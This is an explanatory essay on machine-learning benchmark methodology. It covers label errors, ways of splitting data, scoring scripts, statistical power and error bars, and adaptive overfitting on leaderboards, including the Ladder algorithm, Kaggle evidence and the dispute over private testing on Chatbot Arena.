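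Recent tests on real benchmarks mostly support Hardt where errors are scattered. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that accepting a second answer for doubtful images raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points on one sample. Such corrections still left the model rankings similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations and also found stable rankings, but notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias. In *BenchMarker* (2026), removing badly written multiple-choice questions changed the ranks of some of the ten language models by up to two places, a larger effect than removing the same number at random.

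Systematic errors are harder to detect because they can affect the development and test sets alike. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that errors affect 37% of the development set in BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn questions into database queries. Many pairs of the top 30 systems had development scores too close to separate statistically, yet these pairs kept their order on the hidden test set more often than chance would predict. Both sets may contain the same kinds of error, so that the same systems gain points on each by matching them, but small real differences in ability could produce the same pattern.

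Hardt's defence covers only rankings. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisily labelled web images made to differ from ImageNet in everything but size and number of classes. The main image models of the ImageNet period rank in the same order on both datasets, but accuracy figures generally don't carry over from one dataset to another. The 2016 challenge required more than a ranking, and judging whether a network avoids silly errors requires correct reference answers for the rare and difficult items.

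### Ways to split the data

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out three conditions for a test score to be a sound estimate of how a system will do on new items. The test items must not have been used to build the system, they must be drawn independently from the same population as the new items, and there must be enough of them. Organisers choose that population, often without saying so, when they decide how to split the data.

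A random split is made by shuffling the items and setting some aside for testing. This tests whether a system can handle more of the same material. If the items are sentences, the test set will contain sentences from articles that also appear in training, which makes the task easier because articles repeat themselves. In the usual division of the Penn Treebank, for example, "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training article but only once in the whole test set. Shuffling the sentences would probably have put some of those fifteen occurrences in the test set.

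A split by document keeps each article whole, so it tests whether a system can handle an article it has never seen. Thorsten Brants preferred this kind of split for his part-of-speech tagger, described in *TnT* (2000), because he thought it gave more realistic results. The 2016 split is closer to this kind than to a random one, since the test files come from a different portion of Wikipedia than the training files.

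In a time split, researchers train a system on older material and test it on newer material, as in actual use. This shows whether the system still performs well when vocabulary and subject change. Chemists use time splits when predicting the properties of new compounds. They also group molecules by core structure and keep each group on one side of the split, because a random split would put close relatives of the test molecules in the training set.

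Researchers can also make a split hard on purpose. They might train a system on short sentences and test it on long ones, or group similar items into clusters and hold out whole clusters. For an adversarial split, they look for the test set that differs most from the training set by some measure of distance. These splits test whether a system can apply what it has learned to unfamiliar cases. For text normalization, organisers could hold out every number above a million, or every expression with a certain unit, to see whether a network had learned how to read numbers or had only memorized the ones in its training data.

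### Token overlap in the 2016 data

Keeping the test text apart didn't keep the tokens apart. In the 2016 data, 99.5% of the English test tokens and 98.9% of the Russian ones also occurred somewhere in training. The attention-based network's accuracy was much lower on the rest:

| | Tokens seen in training | Tokens not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% | 90.6% |
| Russian | 99.4% | 86.7% |

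The English test had only about 475 unseen tokens, and the network got about 45 of them wrong. Unseen tokens made up 0.5% of the test but roughly a fifth of the errors. The overall score of 99.7% therefore mostly measures how well the network handles tokens it has seen before. That takes more than memorization, because the right reading of a familiar token can depend on its context. The network also got most of the unseen tokens right, including complicated Russian dates.

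The accuracy gap between seen and unseen tokens also depends on the amount of training data. With the smaller English training set, the overlap fell to 96.9%, but accuracy on unseen tokens rose to 95.0%. This was probably because the unseen tokens were easier, not because the network generalized better. Many tokens missing from 11 million words are ordinary, whereas a token that never occurs in a billion words is likely to be odd.

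A fairer test compares expressions of the same class. Sproat and Jaitly tested the network trained on less data on two collections of English sentences chosen for their measures and sums of money. The ordinary collection had 1,000 sentences, and the unseen one was similar except that none of its measures or sums of money had occurred in training. Without the finite-state filter, accuracy on measures was 97.9% on the ordinary collection and 96.1% on the unseen one, and accuracy on money was 96.5% and 95.5%. So novelty lowered accuracy by one or two points in these classes, much less than the nine points in the overall English figures. The filter raised accuracy on measures by 1.8 points on the unseen collection, compared with 1.2 on the ordinary one.

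### Fixed, random and adversarial splits

Researchers usually keep the split that came with a dataset so that new scores are comparable with old ones. Gorman and Bedrick asked whether the resulting rankings would hold under a different split. They collected nine part-of-speech taggers from 2000 to 2018, each with the best reported result of its time on the usual split of the Penn Treebank, and got six to run. On that split, the six ranked in the published order, and every difference was statistically significant.

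They then retrained and retested all six on 20 random splits of the same corpus. The Stanford tagger had beaten the LAPOS tagger by 97.35% to 97.22% on the standard split. On the random splits, its lead was significant on only one, and it did worse than LAPOS on two. On OntoNotes, its lead was never significant, and it did worse on 14 of the 20 splits. Gorman and Bedrick suggest that the Stanford tagger's advantage reflected the quirks of the standard split and was not a real improvement. They recommend that anyone claiming a new best result also test on random splits.

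Their results are less alarming for the other four neighbouring pairs in the Penn Treebank ranking, which kept their order, with a significant difference in at least 19 of the 20 splits. The size of a lead on the fixed split did not reliably predict whether it would hold, since two of these pairs were closer there than Stanford and LAPOS.

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) argued that random splits are also too easy. They compared several kinds of split on seven language tasks, including adversarial splits, which they made by picking a sentence at random and holding out the sentences most similar to it. They then tested the same kinds of system on new samples of text that users would expect them to handle. For instance, a tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal had to tag news from the Chinese agency Xinhua.

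The table gives their results for six of the tasks. Each figure is the share of a simple baseline's error that the system removed, so 0.8 means it removed 80%. The baseline guesses at random, except in headline generation, where it copies the input sentence.

| Task | Random split | Long sentences held out | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
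| Identifying a word in a sentence | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline generation | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks. Adversarial splits were more accurate on average, but still overestimated it on four. The choice of test data could also change which system scored higher. Removing the tagger's final layer lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952, but raised it on the Xinhua text from 0.927 to 0.930. Søgaard and colleagues therefore recommend using several independent test sets, or several hard splits when new data is unavailable.

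How much this counts against random splits depends on whether the new samples belong to the same population. For the swapped-words task, the new samples came from a different collection of books, Project Gutenberg, which some researchers would call a change of domain. In the tagging task, differences between annotators may account for part of the drop. The tests that split data by time are harder to dismiss. The news classifier did worse on the last year of the same collection, and the emoji predictor did worse on tweets from the day after its training data ended.

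The two papers also address different questions. Gorman and Bedrick wanted to know whether one tagger reliably beats another on a given kind of text, and repeated random splits are a reasonable way to test that. Søgaard and colleagues wanted to know how well a system will do on text that nobody has labelled yet, which reshuffling the old data cannot fully answer. Later work has not settled the matter. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) cites a speech recognition study that favoured random splits, and attributes the disagreement largely to experiments with too few languages, datasets and models.

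In November 2026, Larson and Shah released a program with 31 ways of splitting a dataset (*Splytters*). On five text classification datasets, hard splits lowered accuracy by up to 36.1 points compared with a random split. But a test set can differ greatly from the training data without being harder. On a set of film reviews, one method separated short sentences from long ones almost perfectly, yet accuracy didn't change, because the classifier was about equally good at both.

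Hard splits can also change the gap between systems. Larson and Shah trained two models to sort scanned documents into types, one using only the page image and the other also using the text and layout. On a random split, the second model led by 94.9% to 90.6%. When they held out whole clusters of similar pages, the scores fell to 80.0% and 66.3%, and the lead grew from about 4 points to almost 14. They recommend using more than one kind of hard split because the hardest one varied with the dataset and task. But they didn't test the models on newly collected data, so we can't tell from their results which split best predicts performance in use. For text normalization, a new sample would also need reference answers from a source other than Kestrel, or systems would still get credit for reproducing its errors.

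## Scoring scripts and the size of a real improvement

Two teams can use the same test set and reference answers and still report scores that aren't comparable, because they matched output to answers differently. A shared scoring script prevents this by fixing the measure and smaller details, such as what counts as a word, which variants earn credit and how to score empty output.

### Accuracy, word error rate and BLEU

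Accuracy is the share of test items that a system gets right. It suits text normalization because each token's reading either matches the reference answer or doesn't.

In speech recognition a system can also drop words or add them, so researchers use word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of words the system replaced with others, *D* the number it dropped, *I* the number it added and *N* the number of words in the reference. The script lines up the two texts to make the total *S* + *D* + *I* as small as possible. If the reference is "the recipe calls for two eggs" and the output is "recipe calls for 2 eggs please", the output has one error of each kind, so the rate is 3/6, or 50%.

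BLEU, long the dominant measure in machine translation, combines the shares of a translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a reference translation, and penalizes translations that are too short.

### Incompatible BLEU scores

BLEU depends on tokenization, the division of text into words and punctuation marks. If one team treats "rich-text" as a single word and another splits it, they count different sequences and get different scores for the same translation. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the output of one 2017 translation system in several common ways. Its German-to-English output scored 31.2 with a widely used tokenizer and 33.0 with the official script of the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Across twelve language directions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged about one point.

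No fixed correction would make scores from different scripts comparable, because the official script raised the German–English score by 1.8 points but lowered the English–Russian one by 1.3. Other choices had larger effects. When Post replaced rare words with a placeholder in both the output and the reference, the English–Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4. Allowing a second reference translation raised it from 22.04 to 25.25.

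Published papers often left out these details. Post examined seven influential ones and could not tell which settings four of them had used. Even the test set could be ambiguous. The conference's English–German test from 2014 exists in two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004, and many researchers didn't know this.

To keep users from processing the reference translations themselves, Post released SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the test set, does its own tokenization and prints a line recording every setting. Researchers who work on parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, had long shared a scoring program whose settings file specified details such as whether punctuation counts, so they could compare scores across decades of papers. A shared script can't make BLEU a better measure of translation quality, but it means that a difference between two scores comes from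 the translations.

### Accepted variants and missing output

One of the three errors in the recipe example is unfair. "2" and "two" sound the same, so a speech recogniser cannot determine from the audio which one the reference contains. Organisers can avoid this by converting both texts to a standard form before comparing them. If the script turns "2" into "two", the error rate falls from 50% to 33%.

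Existing programs catch only some of these variants. *ETC-Bench* (Qian, Du and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,098 pairs of sentences in 12 languages that differ only in ways that can't be heard, such as "Sara" and "Sarah". Five standard configurations made the two sentences match, without losing too much meaning, in only 4% to 9% of pairs on average. The collection gives rare kinds of variant as much weight as common ones, so these figures don't measure how often the problem affects real transcripts. Programs can also convert too much. The normalizer that comes with the speech recogniser Whisper made 81 Bengali and Hindi pairs identical by deleting marks that carry meaning, and a scoring script that did this would count wrong words as correct.

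The scoring script also needs a rule for missing answers. Suppose a system answers 92 of 100 items and gets 90 right. Its accuracy is 90% if the script counts the eight missing answers as errors, but 97.8% if it ignores them. Under the second rule, an entrant could raise a score by making the system skip difficult items.

Sproat and Jaitly left tokens out of the score when a network produced no output for them, which they acknowledged gave it "the benefit of the doubt". This made almost no difference overall, but it could matter in small classes. In their Russian test of the finite-state filter, the unfiltered network scored 83.2% on 155 sums of money and the filtered one 79.6% on 157. If the two missing sums are counted as errors, the unfiltered score drops to 82.2% and the gap shrinks by more than a quarter.

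### How an average hides rare errors

A scoring script can apply its rules perfectly and still return a number that has little to do with the claim being tested. In the 2016 English test, 85,755 of the 92,416 tokens are ordinary words or punctuation, so a program that silences punctuation and leaves every other token unchanged would score about 92.8%.

A system that misread all 142 measures but got every other token right would lose only 0.15 points and score 99.85%. It would win the challenge on overall accuracy, ahead of the attention-based network, which scored 99.7% but misread only two measures.

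Most of the network's own errors were also outside the classes that the challenge was about. The published figures imply that it got roughly 136 ordinary words wrong, compared with about 88 tokens in all the listed classes that need special treatment. That gives an accuracy of about 98.7% on those classes combined. Nearly half of the 88 errors were in letter sequences, such as abbreviations that a speaker spells out.

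Balanced accuracy, the plain mean of the accuracies for each class, gives small classes more influence. *How to judge a competition* (Pavão, 2023) recommends it or similar measures when some classes are much larger than others. The network's balanced accuracy on the 15 listed English classes is about 96.0%. The program that converts nothing would get about 13%, since it succeeds in only two classes.

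Equal weights also distort the score, because the test's eight times of day count as much as its 68,029 ordinary words. One more misread time would lower balanced accuracy by 0.83 points, over five times what plain accuracy loses when a system misreads every measure. Reporting each class separately, with its number of items, avoids this and lets readers see that the network's 75% on times means two errors out of eight.

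Scores for each class still count a harmless error, such as the filtered network's "one grams" for "1 g", the same as a misleading one. Organisers could give misleading errors more weight, but the choice of weight may decide the winner. Suppose one system makes ten harmless errors, and another makes two harmless errors and two misleading ones. The second system is better if a misleading error counts as three harmless ones and worse if it counts as five.

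The right score depends on the claim. To rank systems for general use, organisers might weight each error by how serious it would be. The 2016 claim concerned whether a network could avoid a particular kind of error, so the number of misleading errors in each class is more informative than any weighted total. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, similarly recommends average accuracy for assessing typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

 

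### Whether the filter's gain was real

Even when the organisers have chosen the right score, one system may beat another on it by luck. In the main English test, the filter cut the errors on 142 measures from 4 to 1. On a set of 979 measures, it cut them from 21 to 9.

Both versions of the system read the same measures, so a paired test is appropriate. McNemar's test ignores the items that both versions got right or both got wrong, since these can't show which is better. Let *b* be the number that only the filtered version got right, *c* the number that only the unfiltered version got right, and *n* their sum. If the filter makes no real difference, each of these *n* items is equally likely to favour either version, like the toss of a coin. The exact form of the test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

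*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)] / 2ⁿ

Here *m* is the smaller of *b* and *c*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Researchers usually call a difference significant if *p* is below 0.05.

If the filter corrected some readings and broke none, then on the small set *b* is 3 and *c* is 0, so *p* is 2/2³, or 0.25. Three coin tosses all land the same way that often, so the result is weak evidence. On the larger set, *b* is 12 and *c* is 0, so *p* is 2/2¹², or about 0.0005.

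The published totals give only the difference between *b* and *c*, not their separate values. Twelve fewer errors could mean that the filter corrected 12 readings and broke none, or corrected 15 and broke 3. But the filtered version made nine errors, so the filter can't have broken more than nine readings.

| Measures | Errors without filter | Errors with filter | *p* if the filter broke nothing | Highest possible *p* |
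|---|---|---|---|---|
| 142 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 979 | 21 | 9 | 0.0005 | 0.043 |

The gain on the larger set is thus significant even in the worst case. The true value of *p* is probably close to 0.0005, because the filter seems to have caused none of the nine remaining errors. Sproat and Jaitly list seven measures that the grammar didn't match, which left the network to read them alone, and mention "a couple" for which the grammar permitted a wrong reading. Together these would account for all nine. Readers wouldn't have to reconstruct the counts like this if entrants released their output for every item.

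McNemar's test accounts for chance in the choice of test items but not in training. Sproat and Jaitly report two sets of English results for a network trained on the smaller dataset, without the filter. One has six errors on the 142 measures and the other has four. For dates, the accuracies are 97.4% and 99.7%, or about 73 errors and 8. Sproat and Jaitly do not explain the gap, which is larger than many published gains. It doesn't undermine their comparison with the filter, since they appear to have run the same trained network with and without it. But an entrant who trains a new network would have to train it several times to see how much the score varies.

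### Statistical power

The small set could not have shown that the filter worked, because the unfiltered network made only four errors on it. Even a perfect filter would have given a *p* of 0.125. For *p* to fall below 0.05, at least six readings would have had to change, all of them for the better.

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers often treat 80% as the minimum. Power rises with the number of test items and the size of the difference, and also with how often the two systems agree, because agreement leaves less room for chance. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend estimating it by simulation before running an experiment:

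1. Assume a true difference in accuracy and a rate of agreement between the systems.
2. Generate thousands of artificial test results that fit these assumptions.
3. Apply the significance test to each one.
4. Count how often the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

The larger set suggests that the filter corrects about 1.2% of measures. If that is the true rate and the filter introduces no errors, a direct calculation shows that a test with 142 measures has only about 1% power to detect the improvement. The filtered system would tie with the unfiltered one about one time in six. A baseline can therefore go unbeaten on a small test set even when somebody has built a better system.

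Reaching 80% power would take about 650 measures, or some 420,000 tokens of ordinary text. Enough data already existed, since the published scores used only the start of one file, and each file probably held around 17,000 measures. Selecting sentences that contain measures reduces the text needed. The set with 979 measures has about 16,000 tokens, roughly a sixth as many as the main test.

Card and colleagues found that small test sets were a common problem. They studied GLUE, a collection of English language tasks on which researchers competed for the best score, and estimated the smallest gain over the best system that each test could detect with 80% power. In one task, MRPC, systems judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its test has 1,725 items, and the smallest detectable gain was 1.62 points, but papers that claimed a new best result on MRPC reported an average gain of 0.63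 points. For a task with 390,965 question pairs, the smallest detectable gain was 0.11 points, well below the average reported gain of 0.36. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons they examined had adequate power.

With a typical machine translation test set of 2,000 sentences, researchers had about a 75% chance of detecting a true gain of one BLEU point. Differences in tokenization could also change a score by a point, so a one-point lead over a result from another paper was weak evidence of a better system unless both papers used the same scoring script.

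Low power also makes significant results misleading. On 142 measures, a filter that introduces no errors must correct at least six for its gain to be significant, which is a gain of 4.2 points. If its true gain is 1.2 points, every significant result exaggerates it more than threefold. Card and colleagues therefore advise organisers of new shared tasks to base the size of the test set on the smallest difference they want to detect, and to enlarge or retire tests that can no longer detect typical gains.

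### Error bars for language models

Much of the recent guidance concerns large language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out recommendations for analysing their test scores, and later work has refined them. The usual 95% interval for an accuracy *a* on *N* items is:

*a* ± 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*N*)

This works poorly when *N* is small or the accuracy is close to 100%. For the filtered system's 141 correct measures out of 142, the interval runs from 97.9% to an impossible 100.7%. For a perfect score, its width is zero, as if there were no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results with known true accuracy. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests.

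They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which standard software includes and which always stays between 0% and 100%. For the 141 correct measures, the Wilson interval is 96.1% to 99.9%.

Separate confidence intervals are a poor way to compare two systems on the same items. On the 979 measures, the Wilson intervals are 96.7% to 98.6% without the filter and 98.3% to 99.5% with it. They overlap, although the paired test finds a significant difference. Each interval includes uncertainty about how hard the measures in the test set are, which affects both systems alike and largely cancels out in a paired comparison. When only the overall accuracies are available, researchers have to treat the two results as independent, which usually loses precision. For the filter, an unpaired test gives a *p* of about 0.03.

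The width of an error bar also depends on what the score is meant to describe. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which questions ended up in the test. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The 2016 claim was about text the networks had not yet seen, so generalized accuracy is the relevant measure.

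Language models add another source of variation, since the same model may answer the same question differently each time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to run several trials per item, report uncertainty and use power analysis to choose the number of items. It also recommends the same scoring criteria for every model, even where evaluators adapt the prompts. More trials give a better estimate of how a model performs on the chosen questions, but they can't make up for too few questions.

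Questions also differ in how much information they add. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied school maths problems made by changing the details in templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when there were ten problems from each of ten templates. A model that can solve one version of a problem can usually solve the others, so the extra versions add little information.

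The standard correction multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per source and *ρ* measures how similar the results are within a source. Qiu estimated *ρ* at 0.74 for the templates. With ten problems per template, the factor is about 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The effect is weaker in SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software project have less in common, and 40 tasks from two projects carried about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Measures taken from the same Wikipedia article may also resemble one another. If so, the 979 measures contain less evidence than 979 independent ones would, and the true *p* for the filter is somewhat higher than the coin-toss calculation gives.

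## Repeated submissions and leaderboards

These calculations assume that nobody used the test scores to build the system. A leaderboard makes that unlikely, because entrants see a score, change their system and submit again. Some of the changes they keep will suit only the items in the test set. Researchers call it adaptive overfitting when scores rise for this reason but performance on new items does not.

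### How fast a test set can wear out

Testing many systems does little harm if entrants fix all of them before they see any scores. Lecture notes by Geelon So (2017), *Leaderboards*, show why, using a standard result about averages called Hoeffding's inequality. For one system and *n* test items, the probability that test accuracy differs from true accuracy by more than *ε* is at most 2exp(−2*ε*²*n*). For *k* systems, the probability that at least one is off by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability *δ* and solving for *ε* gives:

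*ε* = √(ln(2*k*/*δ*) / (2*n*))

With 10,000 items and *δ* = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 points for one system, 2.3 points for 1,000 systems and 3.0 points for a million.

The formula no longer holds when each system depends on earlier scores. In the worst case the error then grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), so four times as many submissions double it. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt demonstrated this in 2015 with an entrant who learns nothing about the task. Suppose the test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions:

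1. The entrant fills in 1,000 answer sheets by tossing a coin and submits them all.
2. About half of them score above 50%, by luck. The entrant keeps these, which average about 50.4%.
3. For each question, the entrant gives the answer that most of the kept sheets give, and submits the result.

The combined sheet will score about 57% on the leaderboard, because each kept sheet is right slightly more often than wrong and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 sheets, it would score about 64%. On any other questions, the entrant would still get 50%.

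An entrant can do something similar without meaning to cheat. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, point out that the attack resembles the common practice of trying many models and combining the ones that did well. Kaggle, the largest site for machine learning competitions, limits how often teams can submit and how precisely it reports their scores. But rounding has to be coarse to help, because the coin-toss sheets typically differ from 50% by about half a percentage point. Rounding to a tenth of a point would barely slow the attack.

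### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, tells entrants less. It works as follows:

1. The program stores the best score it has shown a team so far. A team's first submission always gets a score.
2. When the team submits a new system, the program computes its accuracy on the test set without showing it.
3. If the accuracy beats the stored score by more than a margin *η*, the program rounds it to the nearest multiple of *η*, shows it and stores it.
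4. Otherwise the program shows the old score again.

With a margin of one point, four submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Accuracy on the test set | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.7% | 88% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 88% |
| 3 | 89.3% | 89% |
| 4 | 88.6% | 89% |

The team can't tell that its second system did better than its first, or that its fourth did worse than its third. In the coin-toss attack, nearly all the sheets would get the same reply, so the entrant wouldn't know which ones to keep.

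The Ladder's guarantee covers only the leaderboard error, not the error in every system's estimated accuracy. The leaderboard error is the largest gap at any point between the score shown and the true accuracy of the best system so far. With high probability, it is at most a constant times (ln(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. The proof relies on the score shown only ever rising, and by at least *η* each time, so it can change only about 1/*η* times. This limits how many different sequences of replies an entrant could receive, and therefore how many different systems those replies could lead to. The bound for systems fixed in advance then covers all of them at once.

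For 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the guarantee's explicit bound in the lecture notes is about 16 points at best, which is far too loose to separate real competitors. But the bound grows slowly with the number of submissions, and a thousand times as many would raise it only to about 19 points.

Organisers also have to choose a margin small enough to register real improvements but large enough to exclude most lucky gains. A second version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new system and the previous best on the same items. This is more lenient than a significance test. If the finite-state filter corrected three of the 142 English measures and broke none, its gain was about 1.7 standard errors and would have counted as an improvement under this version, although McNemar's test could not distinguish it from chance.

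The original Ladder is also vulnerable to an attack that badly biases its scores, described in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017). The paper proposes a new version that resists this attack by adding random noise to each comparison and each score. The new version's error shrinks roughly as 1/*n*<sup>0.4</sup>, where *n* is the size of the test set, instead of 1/*n*<sup>1/3</sup>.

### What happened on Kaggle

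The theory shows that entrants could overfit to a test set, and Kaggle's records provide a good check on whether they do. As in the Netflix contest, entrants see only their scores on the public part of the test set until the deadline, and their scores on the private part determine the winner. If entrants overfit to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average gap between public and private accuracy was under two percentage points, and it was about as likely to favour the private score as the public one, whereas overfitting would have tended to favour the public score.

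Five competitions had larger gaps, but they also had other problems. Three had very small test sets, with 90 to 209 items in at least one part. In a fourth, all the test data came from seven people, and in the fifth, the organisers did not split the test set at random.

The best submissions are more suspect because their makers had probably adapted most to the public scores. In a competition to predict which insurance policy a customer would buy, the top tenth of submissions scored about one point worse on the private part than on the public part. The competition had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public test items. The formula allows an error of 1.1 points even for that many systems fixed in advance. Any overfitting was far below the worst case, √(*k*/*n*), which is 64 points here.

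Roelofs and colleagues found signs of mild overfitting. In most of the competitions they examined in detail, large gaps between public and private scores were more common than chance would predict, and they were most common among the top submissions. They conclude that a small amount of overfitting may have occurred, but it did not invalidate the competitions' overall results, such as which submissions ranked near the top. They also suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

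One of Roelofs and colleagues' main examples is less informative than it looks. A competition to predict voting outcomes drew 35,247 submissions, the most of any accuracy-scored competition they studied, and showed no large gap between public and private scores. But they give two sizes for its public test set, 249,344 items in one table and 696 in another. The lack of a large gap would be much more surprising with 696 items.

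They also question whether limits on reusing a test set make results more reliable. Their data can't settle this, because Kaggle already limited submissions. Its entrants also knew that the prize depended on the private score, which gave them a reason not to tune their models to the public one. Researchers using an ordinary benchmark don't have that incentive, because the score they can see is the one they will report.

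### New tests for old benchmarks

Researchers have checked ordinary benchmarks for overfitting by building a new test set in the same way as the old one and running published models on both. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) did this for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Models scored lower on the new images, by about three points on one version of the new ImageNet test. But later models, whose makers had more time to adapt to the old test, kept their lead on the new one. If that lead had come from overfitting, it should have shrunk.

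The lower scores therefore probably came from small differences between the old and new images. The experiment can't rule out overfitting that raised every model's score by the same amount. Detecting that would take a new test set drawn from exactly the same population as the old one, which is very hard to collect years later.

Language processing has similar evidence from SQuAD, a 2016 test in which systems answer questions about a passage of text. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) found no adaptive overfitting after years of reuse, even on the development set, whose answers had always been public. The same systems did worse on passages from other kinds of source, while people's scores held up much better.

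### Why rankings survive

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised locking test sets in a vault, but researchers put them on the internet. He argues that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, because rankings carry over to new data much better than accuracy figures do. Besides ImageNot, his evidence includes CIFAR-10, where the ranking of popular models mostly agrees with their ranking on ImageNet, although the images are very different. Princeton University Press scheduled Hardt's book of the same title for October 2026, and its description of the book gives the same conclusion about rankings.

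Hardt has helped develop two explanations for why reuse does so little harm. One is that models resemble one another. Mania, Hardt and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong about 85% of images, compared with the roughly 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. A model that makes almost the same mistakes as its predecessors is unlikely to get a lucky score that they didn't also get.

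Similarity between models also helps explain why their rankings are more stable than their accuracies. If two equally accurate models agree on 85% of 50,000 images, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 0.17 percentage points. If they agreed on only 62%, it would be about 0.28.

However, similarity is an incomplete account of adaptive overfitting. Under the ordinary bound, researchers could test 257,397 models fixed in advance on those 50,000 images and expect every score to be within one point of the truth. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold, which is useful, but the worry was about models that were not fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues prove a better bound for that case, but it requires similarity among all the models that researchers might have built if they had seen different scores, and nobody can measure that similarity.

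The other explanation is that researchers behave a little as if the Ladder were in force. They build on systems that beat the record and mostly ignore the rest, so they use only a small part of the information in the scores. This seems plausible for a research field, where people read mainly about successes, but less so for a single team, which sees all of its own scores and can learn from the bad ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* considered this explanation and another, and found little evidence for preferring either.

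Mania and colleagues also cite work suggesting that tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit, since a random guess is rarely right. That should help in text normalization, but an entrant with two plausible readings for each token could reduce the task to a series of yes-or-no questions.

Hardt doesn't expect this stability to carry over automatically to large language models. Their makers train them on different, largely unknown collections of web text, so one model's training data may include far more material like the test than another's. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Many language model benchmarks also combine scores from dozens of tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the models at the top.

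### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Entrants can also gain without changing their systems, by testing several and reporting only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accuse major AI companies of doing this on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On such a scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of contests, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

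Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and then publish one. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its April 2025 release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

Singh and colleagues measured the advantage of testing several versions by entering two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them work. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also ran a simulation, but report its results inconsistently. A summary of their findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

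LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for. It dismissed the simulation because the result depends on how much the versions vary, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated that a company that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

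They also noted that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the best of several noisy ratings benefits from the noise. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points per copy, so the best of 27 identical models would be rated about 22 points too high on average. This is enough to pass several competitors, but well short of 100 points. A larger gain would require versions that really differed in how much voters liked them.

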